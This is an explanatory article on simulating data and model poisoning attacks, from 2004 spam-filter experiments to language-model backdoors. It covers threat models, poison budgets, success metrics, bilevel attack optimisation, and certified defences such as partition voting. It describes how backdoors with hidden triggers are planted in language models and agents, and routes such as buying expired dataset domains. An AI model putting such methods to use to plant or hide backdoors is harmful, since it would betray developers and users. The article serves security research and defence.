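# Simulated data and model poisoning attacks in the development of machine-learning systems

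## What data and model poisoning are, and how an attack is simulated

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters using examples. A modern spam filter's rule for separating junk from ordinary mail, for instance, comes from the mail in its training set, so anyone who can change that mail can change the rule without access to the program. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or relabels training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters themselves, by tampering with a ready-made model that the developer builds on or with a parameter update used in training.

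Researchers and developers simulate such attacks on their own models because poisoning is hard to study after the fact. When a finished model misbehaves, people can seldom tell whether an attacker, a careless labeller or chance caused it. In a simulated attack, the experimenter knows which samples are poisoned and can train a second model without them to compare the two.

### Where tampering can happen

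In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning as an attack made during the training stage, even if the damage appears only when the system is in use. This stage has many steps, and a language model (a system trained to predict and produce text) goes through most of them.

The developer starts by collecting text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can add text to this collection by publishing it where the developer's crawler will pick it up, even without having a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can feasibly do this at web scale through public discussion interfaces, where visitors can write on somebody else's page.

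When a model learns from labelled examples, an attacker can also poison it by changing the labels, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail. Researchers call this label flipping, and it does not require specially crafted text. Often, though, the attacker cannot control the labels. In NIST's example of malware detection, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures determine the labels. The attacker must then craft files that corrupt the model even when they are labelled correctly. This is called clean-label poisoning, and for backdoors it typically takes more poisoned samples than an attack in which the attacker controls the labels.

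Before training, developers score the documents they have collected for quality, screen them for harmful content and discard those that fail. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that poison has to survive this selection to have any effect, yet most earlier studies put it straight into the training set. Graf and her co-workers built an analysis, HALFLIFE, to estimate how much hostile content gets through crawling and curation. These losses affect how almost any result in the field should be read. If a simulated attack succeeds with 100 poisoned documents, it shows that 100 are enough in the *final* training set. If a planted document has a one-in-ten chance of getting that far (its inclusion probability), the attacker must plant about 1,000.

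Training then has two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on the whole filtered corpus. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples to turn it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed an outsider who can reach only the pretraining text, reasoning that developers usually curate post-training data privately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, are less sure that post-training data is out of an attacker's reach. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could infiltrate them, although there is less research on how practical this would be.

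Many developers skip pretraining and adapt a model that someone else has trained. Whoever prepared that model could have tampered with its parameters, and developers can't undo this by being careful with their own data. An attacker with access to the training code can also tamper with that; NIST gives a modified random number generator as one example. Some systems keep collecting training data while in use, such as a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections.

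### Two uses of "model poisoning"

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components used in training, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows. The article requires high-risk systems to be resilient against such attacks.

Researchers on federated learning use the term "model poisoning" differently. In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train one model together. Each client trains on its own data and sends a parameter update to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared model. A malicious client can corrupt its local data and then train on it normally, or it can send the server a made-up update. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) calls the first "data poisoning" and reserves "model poisoning" for the second.

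*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that in this setting data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned data produce a corrupted update that a client free to send any update could have sent directly. Data poisoning may therefore be strictly weaker. A single client can sometimes compromise the whole process with invented updates, while serious damage through data may take many clients. But data poisoning is easier to carry out, since the attacker only has to influence the data a client collects and doesn't need to change its software.

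This relation holds only because a client sends updates. Someone who posts comments on a web page has no parameters to submit, so for a language model trained in one place, data poisoning is a separate route from model poisoning. NIST uses "model poisoning" for both malicious federated updates and tampering by suppliers. Readers of a paper on defences have to check which kind it covers, because a rule for combining client updates doesn't protect against a tampered download.

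### What the attacker wants

Cinà (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, distinguishes indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning by the attacker's goal. In an indiscriminate attack on a mail filter, the attacker wants the filter to do badly on all mail, until its users switch it off. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular rival's invoices to land in the spam folder while the filter sorts all other mail as before. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so that any message with the right word or pattern gets through.

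How easily a developer notices a poisoning attack depends on the attacker's goal. According to NIST, general degradation usually shows up as lower scores on standard performance measures. A good backdoor leaves those scores roughly unchanged. When Hu and colleagues tested their four-billion-parameter models on a set of general benchmarks, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

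Some attacks don't fit neatly into these categories. Souly and colleagues planted a "denial-of-service" attack that makes the model produce gibberish. This resembles general degradation, but it is a backdoor because the gibberish comes only after a trigger. Backdoor attackers also don't always have to deliver the trigger themselves. One trigger that Hu and colleagues tested is ordinary text that could occur naturally on the machines of a chosen organisation, so the victim's own work could supply it after training. NIST's description of backdoors as the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time is therefore no longer quite right.

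### Poisoning and hostile inputs

An attacker can also target a finished model without having tampered with its training. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request to get around the model's safeguards. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) places prompt injection and jailbreaks at deployment, and data poisoning mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) draws the pipeline as arrows between data and algorithms and describes attackers by the arrow they can corrupt. To check whether an attack depends on poisoning, a researcher can give the same input to a model trained without the poison. If that model also fails,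 the attack did not need the poison.

Early tests on POPFile show how easily the two are confused. POPFile is a spam filter that its user trains by sorting mail. It counts how often each word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail (ham), and uses Bayes' rule to combine the counts into a probability that a new message is spam. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks on POPFile that he presented at a 2004 spam conference at MIT.

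In one of them he added random words to a short spam message, with no feedback from the victim's side. This failed, and only 0.04% of the doctored messages got through. In the other he put a web bug into each message, a remote image that notified the sender when the message had arrived, and used the notifications to train the attacker's own Bayesian system on the added words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would carry spam past that user's filter. But 10,000 messages is far too many to send to reach one mailbox, and the attack stops working if the user disables remote images.

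People called this Bayesian poisoning. By present definitions both attacks are closer to evasion, because the sender was looking for inputs that the filter, as its user had trained it, would misclassify. A follow-up, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006), describes a spam message that first evades the filter and then poisons its training data. The message repeated one common English word 1,000 times. POPFile counted every repetition, and because the word was very slightly more common in ham, the message passed. When the user correctly reclassified it as spam, the correction added the message to the training database and raised the word's spam count by 1,000. After three such messages and corrections, POPFile classed as spam a harmless personal email that it had earlier rated as ham with a probability of 0.999999.

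NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, but a 2004 experiment would also meet NIST's definition. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Graham-Cumming reports that the filter's precision (the share of messages classed as spam that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

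### Staging an attack, step by step

A simulation of a poisoning attack goes as follows.

1. Fix a threat model: write down the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.
2. Train a clean baseline on the untampered data.
3. Copy the data and poison the copy, within the budget.
4. Train again on the poisoned copy and keep everything else the same.
5. Test both models on ordinary inputs and on inputs that contain the trigger or the target.

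The same 2006 article by Graham-Cumming contains an experiment with nearly all of these parts. His attacker could send any number of messages to a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. Suppose the filter scores a word by dividing the number of spam messages that contain it, *n*, by the number of all spam messages, *N*. Each junk message containing only one made-up word then raises *N* without changing *n* for real spam words, so their scores slowly fall. He ran the test eleven times, with doses from zero to 100 junk messages per genuine spam, and fed the filter the same real mail in the same order each time. At dose zero, the clean baseline, the filter caught 99.80% of 3,417 spam messages; at the highest dose it caught just under 97%. The attacker had sent 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. Poison made up about 97 of every 100 messages in that last run, and Graham-Cumming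 called the attack real but impractical. He could reach that verdict because he tested a range of doses; a single run at the top dose would have shown an effect but not how slowly it grew.

Step 4 takes more care with neural networks because training involves chance (the starting parameters, the order of the data), so two models trained on identical data still differ somewhat. Experimenters therefore repeat each run with several random seeds. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, data size and number of poisoned documents, 72 in all. Hu and colleagues used three seeds for their main poisoned models but trained each clean baseline only once. That is understandable given the cost of pretraining, but it leaves unknown how much clean models would have differed from one another on those benchmarks.

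The test inputs also have to be new. If they repeat the poisoned documents, a high score may only show that the model memorised them. Hu and colleagues drew about 1,000 test prompts per trigger from topics they had excluded from the poisoned data. They also tested after every stage of training. Immediately after pretraining, the attack seemed weak because the model had not yet learned the conversational format in which the attack would later work. The backdoor emerged after the first stage of clean post-training, so testing only the pretrained model would have underestimated the threat.

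### Measuring the result

Three fractions carry most of the results. Souly and colleagues use all of them for a backdoor that makes a model switch language.

- Attack success rate: triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, divided by all triggered test cases.
- Clean accuracy: ordinary test cases in which the model behaves correctly, divided by all ordinary test cases.
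- Near-trigger accuracy: test cases with a similar but wrong trigger in which the planted behaviour stays away, divided by all such cases.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden hopes for a high value on all three. "Correctly" means the right label for a classifier, but in the language-switching test it means only that the model did not switch languages. A model that answered in bad English would still score perfectly, so detecting that requires a separate test of ability.

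In a hypothetical example, a website trains a classifier on 20,000 labelled comments to decide which comments to allow and which to remove. An experimenter replaces 100 of them with poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, aiming to make the classifier allow any abusive comment that mentions a certain fictitious product. The product's name is the trigger, and the near-miss trigger is the same name with one letter changed.

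| Test set and what counts | Cases | Poisoned model | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments with the trigger, wrongly allowed | 400 | 340 (85%) | 24 (6%) |
| Ordinary comments, sorted correctly | 1,000 | 940 (94.0%) | 945 (94.5%) |
| Abusive comments with the near-miss trigger, correctly removed | 200 | 180 (90%) | 188 (94%) |

The attack success rate is 85%, but the clean model also lets through 24 of the same 400 comments, so the poison accounts for a difference of 316 cases, or 79 percentage points. If the experimenter had picked borderline comments and the clean model had allowed 300 of them, the poison would account for only 40 cases at the same 85% success rate. The poisoned model gets five fewer answers right on 1,000 ordinary comments, which could easily be chance. On the near-miss comments it makes 20 mistakes, compared with the clean model's 12, so the backdoor responds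 fairly precisely to its trigger.

Attack success rates are also comparable only if they count success in the same way. Hu and colleagues gave their agent 32 tries at each triggered prompt and counted a success if at least one try produced the attacker's command. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs to succeed only once, which is fair, but this rule raises the rates considerably. If a model produces the command on 5% of single tries, and the tries are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in 32 tries is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. They also report single-try rates.

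In the controls, the clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger, and the poisoned models produced it without the trigger in at most 0.06% of individual samples. At that rate, with 32 tries per prompt, the command could appear at least once for up to 1.9% of prompts. That is negligible beside the 92.7% success rate of the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, but close to the 2.1% rate of the smallest model with a rare string as the trigger.

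## The attackers that simulations assume

An attack success rate means little without the threat model, which states what the experimenter assumed the attacker could do. A rate of 85% is alarming if the attacker could only post comments on a public website, but roughly what one would expect if the attacker could rewrite the training set. Cinà complains that researchers have often unfairly compared attacks that rest on quite different assumptions.

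### What the experimenter has to decide

The attacker's goal affects both what to measure and how much poison to expect. In the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker who only flips labels may need to flip a large percentage of them to make a classifier worse in general, but can change the verdict on one chosen input by inserting several samples with the wrong label. A developer whose model withstands 1% of flipped labels in a test of general accuracy has therefore learned very little about whether somebody could change the verdict on a single customer. A test that only counts errors would also miss the "sponge" poisoning that Cinà studied, in which the attacker wants the model to use more energy and respond more slowly.

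Attackers also differ in how much they know. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries to the model. Gray-box attackers fall in between. One might know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data from the same distribution as the training data. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider could find it. According to Cinà, most papers on poisoning clustering algorithms, which group unlabelled data, assume that the attacker knows both the data and the algorithm perfectly. Less informed attackers are more realistic, but researchers have studied them far less.

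Attackers can learn more about their target, though. According to *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE keeps updating, an attacker can read a company's research papers and engineering blogs, collect public datasets and models that resemble the company's own, use them to train a stand-in model, and rehearse the attack offline, where the company can't see it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers designing poison against the stand-in and then using it on the real model. A company that publishes its training recipe, or starts from an open model, should therefore assume at least a gray-box attacker.

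Simulations also make assumptions about what the attacker can do to the data. The July 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue lists adding, removing and modifying samples, altering labels, and manipulating feedback or the way a developer collects data. The powers an experimenter grants greatly affect how difficult the attack is. Control over labels makes a targeted attack so easy that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning without it. An attacker who can delete the clean examples that contradict the poison should also need less poison.

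The point where poison enters the data can contradict the rest of the threat model. An experimenter who adds poison directly to the final training set has in effect simulated an attacker with write access to it, even if the paper describes the attacker as a stranger on the web.

An attacker who needs to stay hidden can't do everything its access allows. Suppose a contractor delivers 1,000 labelled examples and a reviewer reads a random 50. If the contractor has poisoned 100 examples, the chance that the reviewer misses them all is less than half a percent. With 10 poisoned examples, it is about 60%. This assumes that the reviewer recognises poison on sight, which is optimistic if the labels are correct and the samples look ordinary. Vassilev and colleagues report the same trade-off for automatic methods of cleaning training data, which work better when the attacker controls a relatively large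 fraction of it. A simulation in which nobody checks the data removes this trade-off and will tend to overstate the danger.

### Budgets as a count and as a share

Experimenters state the poison budget either as a share of the training data or as a number of samples. For language models, they often measure the share in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A small share may be only a few samples in a small dataset but a very large number in a large one.

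In a training set of 100 billion tokens, a 0.1% share is 100 million tokens. That is about 238 times as much as 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which total 420,000 tokens. The gap grows with the size of the dataset. The largest set in the table below has 11 trillion tokens, which a model with 520 billion parameters may require, according to an estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

| Training set | 0.1% of it | The same in documents of 1,680 tokens | 250 such documents as a share |
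|---|---|---|---|
| 420 million tokens | 420,000 tokens | 250 | 0.1% |
| 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | about 59,500 | 0.00042% |
| 11 trillion tokens | 11 billion tokens | about 6.5 million | 0.0000038% |

If an attack needs to poison a fixed share of the dataset, the attacker must supply more poison as the dataset grows, so a developer gains some protection just by collecting more text. If it needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, collecting more text does not increase the number required and makes the poison harder to find. Only experiments can determine which is true of a given attack; Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number was enough in the language models they tested. A result of "0.1% poison" on a small dataset therefore does not show how much an attacker would need on a large one, unless the experiments also varied the size of the dataset.

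The size of a poisoning attack is sometimes best measured against the amount of clean data about its target, rather than by the total count of poisoned samples or their share of the whole training set. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets a group of inputs that share certain features. Vassilev and colleagues report that this takes a small number of poisoned samples, in proportion to the size of the group. If the same holds for text, an attacker who wants to change what a model writes about a company might compete with 200 honest documents if the company is obscure and with millions if it is famous, even within the same corpus. Experimenters would help their readers by stating how much clean data the training set contains about the target.

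Defenders also make assumptions about the attacker's budget. Madani and Vlajic, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, built an intrusion detector on the assumption that poison makes up less than 2% of the data. To break that assumption, an attacker would have to plant 2,000 records in a set of 100,000, but only ten in a set of 500.

### How hard the attacker tries

Two attackers with the same budget can spend it very differently. With random poison, the attacker mislabels examples picked at random, or repeats one simple pattern. With optimised poison, the attacker computes which samples would do the most harm. Write *D* for the clean data, *P* for a set of poisoned samples within the budget, and *θ* for the model's parameters. The attacker then looks for

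*P* that maximises *H*(*θ\**(*P*)), where *θ\**(*P*) is the *θ* that minimises the training loss on *D* ∪ *P*.

Here *H* measures how closely the trained model's behaviour matches the attacker's goal. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker has to train a model on each candidate *P* to score it. This takes far too much computation for large models, so attackers use shortcuts. One of them, gradient alignment, adjusts the poisoned samples so that each training step on them moves the parameters in roughly the direction the attacker wants.

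Both kinds of test can mislead. Random poison probably understates what a skilled attacker could do with the same budget, so a model that withstands 1% random mislabelling offers only weak evidence of security. Optimised poison may require white-box access to the model and its training data, which few attackers have.

When a simulation tests a defence, it also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. A fixed attacker prepares the poison without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker designs the poison around it. The best-known evidence comes from evasion, where Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. Something similar has happened in federated learning, where many servers use rules that try to identify and exclude malicious updates. An adaptive attacker can add a constraint to the optimisation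 so that the update still does harm but looks ordinary enough to pass.

A more fundamental reason to test defences against adaptive attackers is that any detector must make some assumption about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that without one, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Their own method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. An adaptive attacker looks for poison that violates the detector's assumption. Catching fixed poison shows only that the assumption holds for that poison.

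Experimenters sometimes deliberately give the simulated attacker more power than a real one is likely to have. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate defences. Suppose an attacker has full knowledge, control over labels and direct access to the final training set, and the attack still works in only 3% of cases. A weaker attacker with the same goal and budget should do no better, so the developer can treat 3% as an upper bound and turn to other problems. If the attack works in 95% of cases, the developer doesn't yet know what a weaker attacker could do, and should repeat the test, removing the attacker's powers one at a time.

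However, the bound is reliable only if the attack is strong. If the experimenter grants full knowledge but uses a method that ignores most of it, a better method might reach 60% instead of 3%. A failed attack shows only that the best method tried did not work. Ruling out every method within a given budget requires a proof.

### Four reference attackers

Most of these choices go together, because an attacker's position determines what he or she can access. Four positions cover most of the simulated attacks in the literature.

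A member of the public who can only post on the web can add to the pretraining text and, where a system learns from its users, to the feedback. This attacker doesn't set labels and can't see what the developer's filters discard. Since each post takes some effort, the natural budget is a number of posts, which has to allow for the losses that Graf and colleagues set out to estimate. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker with some money could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker would then control whole pages instead of a comment on someone else's article.

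A data supplier or labelling contractor reaches smaller and more influential datasets. MITRE notes that developers of private datasets often hire outside labelling services, where an attacker can poison the data by changing labels. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes a supplier who publicly releases a poisoned dataset, either a new one or an altered version of an existing one. These attackers can poison no more examples than they supply or label. A contractor who labels 5% of a 20,000-example dataset handles 1,000 examples. Poisoning only a tenth of these to avoid notice would affect 100 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset. Ordinary quality control can reduce this further. If three people label each item and the majority decides, one dishonest labeller cannot change the result when the other two agree.

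An insider can change anything their account can write to, which may include filtered data, training code and saved models. According to MITRE, an outsider with stolen credentials can gain the same access. This attacker doesn't have to get anything past a web crawler or a quality filter, and may not need poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the Dropout Attack, in which the attacker lowers the model's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating the random choices made during training. Cleaning the data would not stop this attack, because it leaves the data unchanged. Within those permissions, how much an insider can change is limited only by what colleagues or an audit would detect.

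The publisher of a pre-trained model controls everything up to the release and nothing afterwards. A budget set as a count or share of training examples makes little sense here, because the attacker controls the entire training set. The more important measure is how much further training the planted behaviour survives. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after other developers had fine-tuned the model or given it additional safety training. The publisher can also attack without changing the parameters, which a developer who inspects only the parameters would miss. In July 2026 MITRE added a technique of this kind, in which the attacker changes files that come with the model and assemble its prompts, for instance to insert hidden instructions.

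Neither NIST nor MITRE specifies budgets for the attackers it describes, so the figures in the table are illustrative. The last column lists the assumption to question first.

| Attacker | Stages within reach | Plausible budget | Assumption most often too generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Pretraining text; user feedback, if the system learns from it | Hundreds to a few thousand planted documents, before losses | Everything planted reaches the training set |
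| Data supplier or labelling contractor | Labels, fine-tuning data and human ratings; purchased or downloaded datasets | Part of one delivery, such as 100 of 20,000 examples | Nobody checks the delivery |
| Insider with write access | Any data, code or saved model the account can change | No fixed number; as much as audits would miss | One account can change everything and leave no trace |
| Publisher of a pre-trained model | Everything before release | The publisher's entire training run | The victim picks this model and barely retrains it |

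The right response to an experimental result therefore depends on the attacker. Suppose that 100 mislabelled examples out of 20,000 are enough to plant a backdoor. The contractor above could realistically do this, so the developer should check deliveries more closely. An insider could do it in an afternoon, so the developer should also review who can edit the training set. The member of the public has no control over the labels, so the developer can infer almost nothing about that attacker from this result. The experimenter would have to run a clean-label version to test whether that attacker could plant a backdoor.

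### Where the NIST and MITRE taxonomies differ

In their scheme for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that classify or predict, they list six capabilities, including control over training data, the model and source code. One of the six, "label limit", is a restriction, since it marks attackers who can't choose the labels. MITRE organises its catalogue around the course of an attack, with 16 "tactics", which are aims such as gaining initial access or keeping a foothold, and the techniques attackers use to achieve them. The NIST scheme is therefore more convenient for specifying an experiment, and MITRE's for working out how an attacker could reach the position the experiment assumes.

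They also differ in scope. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms around an AI system to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, while MITRE includes phishing, stolen accounts and malware inside model files. A developer who plans only with the NIST capabilities might therefore list "control of source code" in the threat model without considering how the attacker got it.

Sources also define "poisoning" differently. NIST treats data poisoning and model poisoning as separate categories. MITRE's entry on poisoning a model includes both changing the parameters directly and training the model on poisoned data, so a single attack can fall under both that entry and the one on training data. An earlier version of the training-data entry, *Poison Training Data*, describes planting a weakness that a trigger later activates. The July 2026 version also covers targeted errors, bias and general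 degradation. Readers of an older paper that cites the entry only by its number should check which version it means.

MITRE also rates each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised. It rates training-data poisoning as realised and model poisoning as only demonstrated. These ratings apply to techniques as a whole, so a developer can't infer from "realised" that a particular attack would work on a particular pipeline.

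Neither taxonomy specifies the attacker's budget, meaning how much data the attacker can poison. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who controls "a subset of the training data", and MITRE describes one who adds, removes or modifies samples. Villa and colleagues define security more formally, as a game between an attacker and a system, but they also omit the budget. Their settings specify whether the attacker can see the model and whether he or she can inject data during learning. Each setting is either on or off, so an attacker who can plant one document has the same setting as one who can plant a million.

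## Theory: what the worst case allows

The theory of poisoning starts with a limit on the attacker, who might be allowed to add at most *m* samples of their choice to a training set. A theorem can cover every choice the attacker could make, while an experiment shows only how much damage one particular choice does. So far, theorists have proved such theorems only for fairly simple models or for systems built in a special, resource-intensive way.

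### The attacker's problem

Written out with its budget, the two-level problem from the previous section is:

maximise *H*(*θ\**(*P*)) over every set *P* of at most *m* samples,

where *θ\**(*P*) is the *θ* that minimises the sum of *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) over all samples (*x*, *y*) in *D* ∪ *P*.

As before, *D* is the clean data, *P* is the poison and *H* is the damage the attacker wants. The lower line is the developer's ordinary training. Its loss *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) is a non-negative number that measures how badly a model with parameters *θ* predicts a sample's label *y* from its input *x*. For a general attack, *H* could be the average loss on clean test data. For a targeted attack, the attacker wants a *low* loss on a wrong answer they choose, so the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) writes that version as one minimisation inside another.

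Some cases can be solved by hand. Suppose a courier company predicts the same delivery time for every parcel, and training minimises the squared error. Then *θ* is a single number, and training sets it to the average of the records. There are 95 honest records, averaging 20 minutes, and the attacker can add five more through a web form that accepts anything up to 120 minutes. The best attack is to enter 120 five times, which raises the prediction from 20 to 25 minutes.

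This was easy because a formula gives the result of training. Attackers can do something similar for some classical models, such as support vector machines. Their training problem is convex, so any point where the slope of the loss is zero minimises the loss. The attacker can therefore replace "the *θ* that minimises the loss" with the equation "slope equals zero", and use calculus to work out how the trained model shifts when a poisoned sample shifts. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) says that early attacks worked this way, but that the calculation takes too much computation for neural networks. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that two-level problems are NP-hard in general, even with a linear upper level and a quadratic lower one, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

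To solve the problem exactly for a deep network, the attacker would have to trace the effect of each poisoned pixel back through all of training, perhaps many thousands of steps. *Witches' Brew* (2020) calls this intractable, and attackers use approximations instead. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the 2017 back-gradient method solves the lower problem only roughly, with several steps of gradient descent. MetaPoison (2020) applied the same idea to realistic networks and was the first attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The gradient alignment described earlier avoids tracing back through training. An attacker who can't see the victim's model also has to do these calculations on a stand-in model, or surrogate.

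Each of these shortcuts can miss a better *P*, so an attack found with one gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. If the courier company's attacker thought only of entering 60 minutes, the prediction would shift by two minutes, and a developer who saw only this test would underestimate the danger by more than half.

### An upper bound for filtered data

An upper bound on the damage from poisoning has to account for all possible poisoned data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived such a bound for developers who discard outliers and then train a classifier with a convex loss. Their attacker knows the clean data and the developer's method, and can add samples but not change existing ones.

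Their argument goes roughly as follows. If the dataset is large, the model's average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data. Adding the losses on the poison can only increase the total, since losses are never negative. So the total training loss, poison included, limits the damage. Now pick any fixed *θ*. Training finds the parameters with the smallest total loss, so the total for *θ* must be at least as large as the total for the trained model. And the worst poison against a fixed *θ* is easy to describe, because the attacker just repeats the single worst sample that the filter lets through. With *n* clean samples, this gives

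damage ≤ *U*(*θ*) = (average loss of *θ* on *D*) + (*m*/*n*) × (largest loss of *θ* on any sample that passes the filter).

Since this is true for every *θ*, the developer can search for the *θ* that minimizes *U*. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst sample for the current *θ* and adjusting *θ* to reduce the loss on it. The worst samples it finds together form a real attack, which gives a lower bound on the same total loss. For convex losses, the two bounds converge as the dataset grows.

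The bound is approximate because it assumes that results on the training data carry over to new data, and that the filter doesn't discard clean samples that matter to the model. It can still be informative. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the developer an ideal filter, which removes samples far from the true centre of their class. They then added poison equal to 30% of the clean data (about 23% of the combined set). On two tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, and the upper bounds were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, adding only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because reviews contain so many irrelevant words that an attacker can do a lot of harm with samples that don't look like outliers.

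No real developer has the ideal filter, though. When the filter had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could move the centres too, and 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. The 7% bound still holds, but only for a filter that the attacker can't influence. With poison of 5% or less, the framework could still certify both image tasks. Later attacks got past several common filters, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) leaves open whether the same framework can handle filters that discard samples with a high loss.

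### Certificates from a vote

A bound on average error does not rule out an error on the case an attacker targets. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for each prediction, and it works with deep networks.

The developer divides the training data into *k* parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a number. For images, the hash can be the sum of the pixel values. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Because the hash depends only on the sample itself, an inserted sample affects only one part and can change only one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, so the developer sorts the samples in each part and fixes the random seed.

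Suppose 51 models vote on whether to remove a comment, and "remove" beats "allow" by 40 to 11. In the worst case, each inserted sample switches one model's vote from "remove" to "allow", which cuts the lead by two. The vote would then be 26 to 25 for removal after 14 insertions and 25 to 26 after 15, so the prediction is guaranteed to withstand any 14 insertions but not 15. In practice it may well withstand more, since one bad sample rarely changes a model's vote. Replacing a sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can change two models' votes, so the guarantee covers only seven replacements.

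The developer doesn't need clean data to start with, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. If the training set already contains 14 poisoned samples and the vote is 40 to 11, removing them would not change the result. The certificate can also cover backdoors, because 14 poisoned samples can plant a backdoor in at most 14 of the 51 models, and the rest vote as they would have without the poison. It covers a backdoor only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

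In general, surviving *r* insertions takes a lead of at least 2*r* + 1 votes. In Souly and colleagues' language models, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Surviving that many insertions takes a lead of 501, or 500 if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner. For a lead of 501, the developer needs at least 501 separately trained models, even if they all agree. If a fifth of them vote for the runner-up, the developer needs 835.

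The extra training may be manageable, because each sample goes into only one model. The bigger problem is how little data each model trains on. If a developer split a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens this way, each of the 501 models would train on about 200 million, and the developer would have to run all 501 to produce each token of an answer. The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results for 60,000 handwritten digits and for the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. "Changes certified" is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. Total training time is their time per model multiplied by the number of models.

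| Data | Models | Changes certified | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Training on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 2.4 hours |
| Photographs | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% | 5 hours |

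The certificate easily covers 250 insertions on the digits, but on the photographs its median never exceeds nine. Adding models lowers that median because each model then trains on fewer photographs, and 200 are too few to learn ten kinds of object. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong on more than half the images, so the median is undefined.

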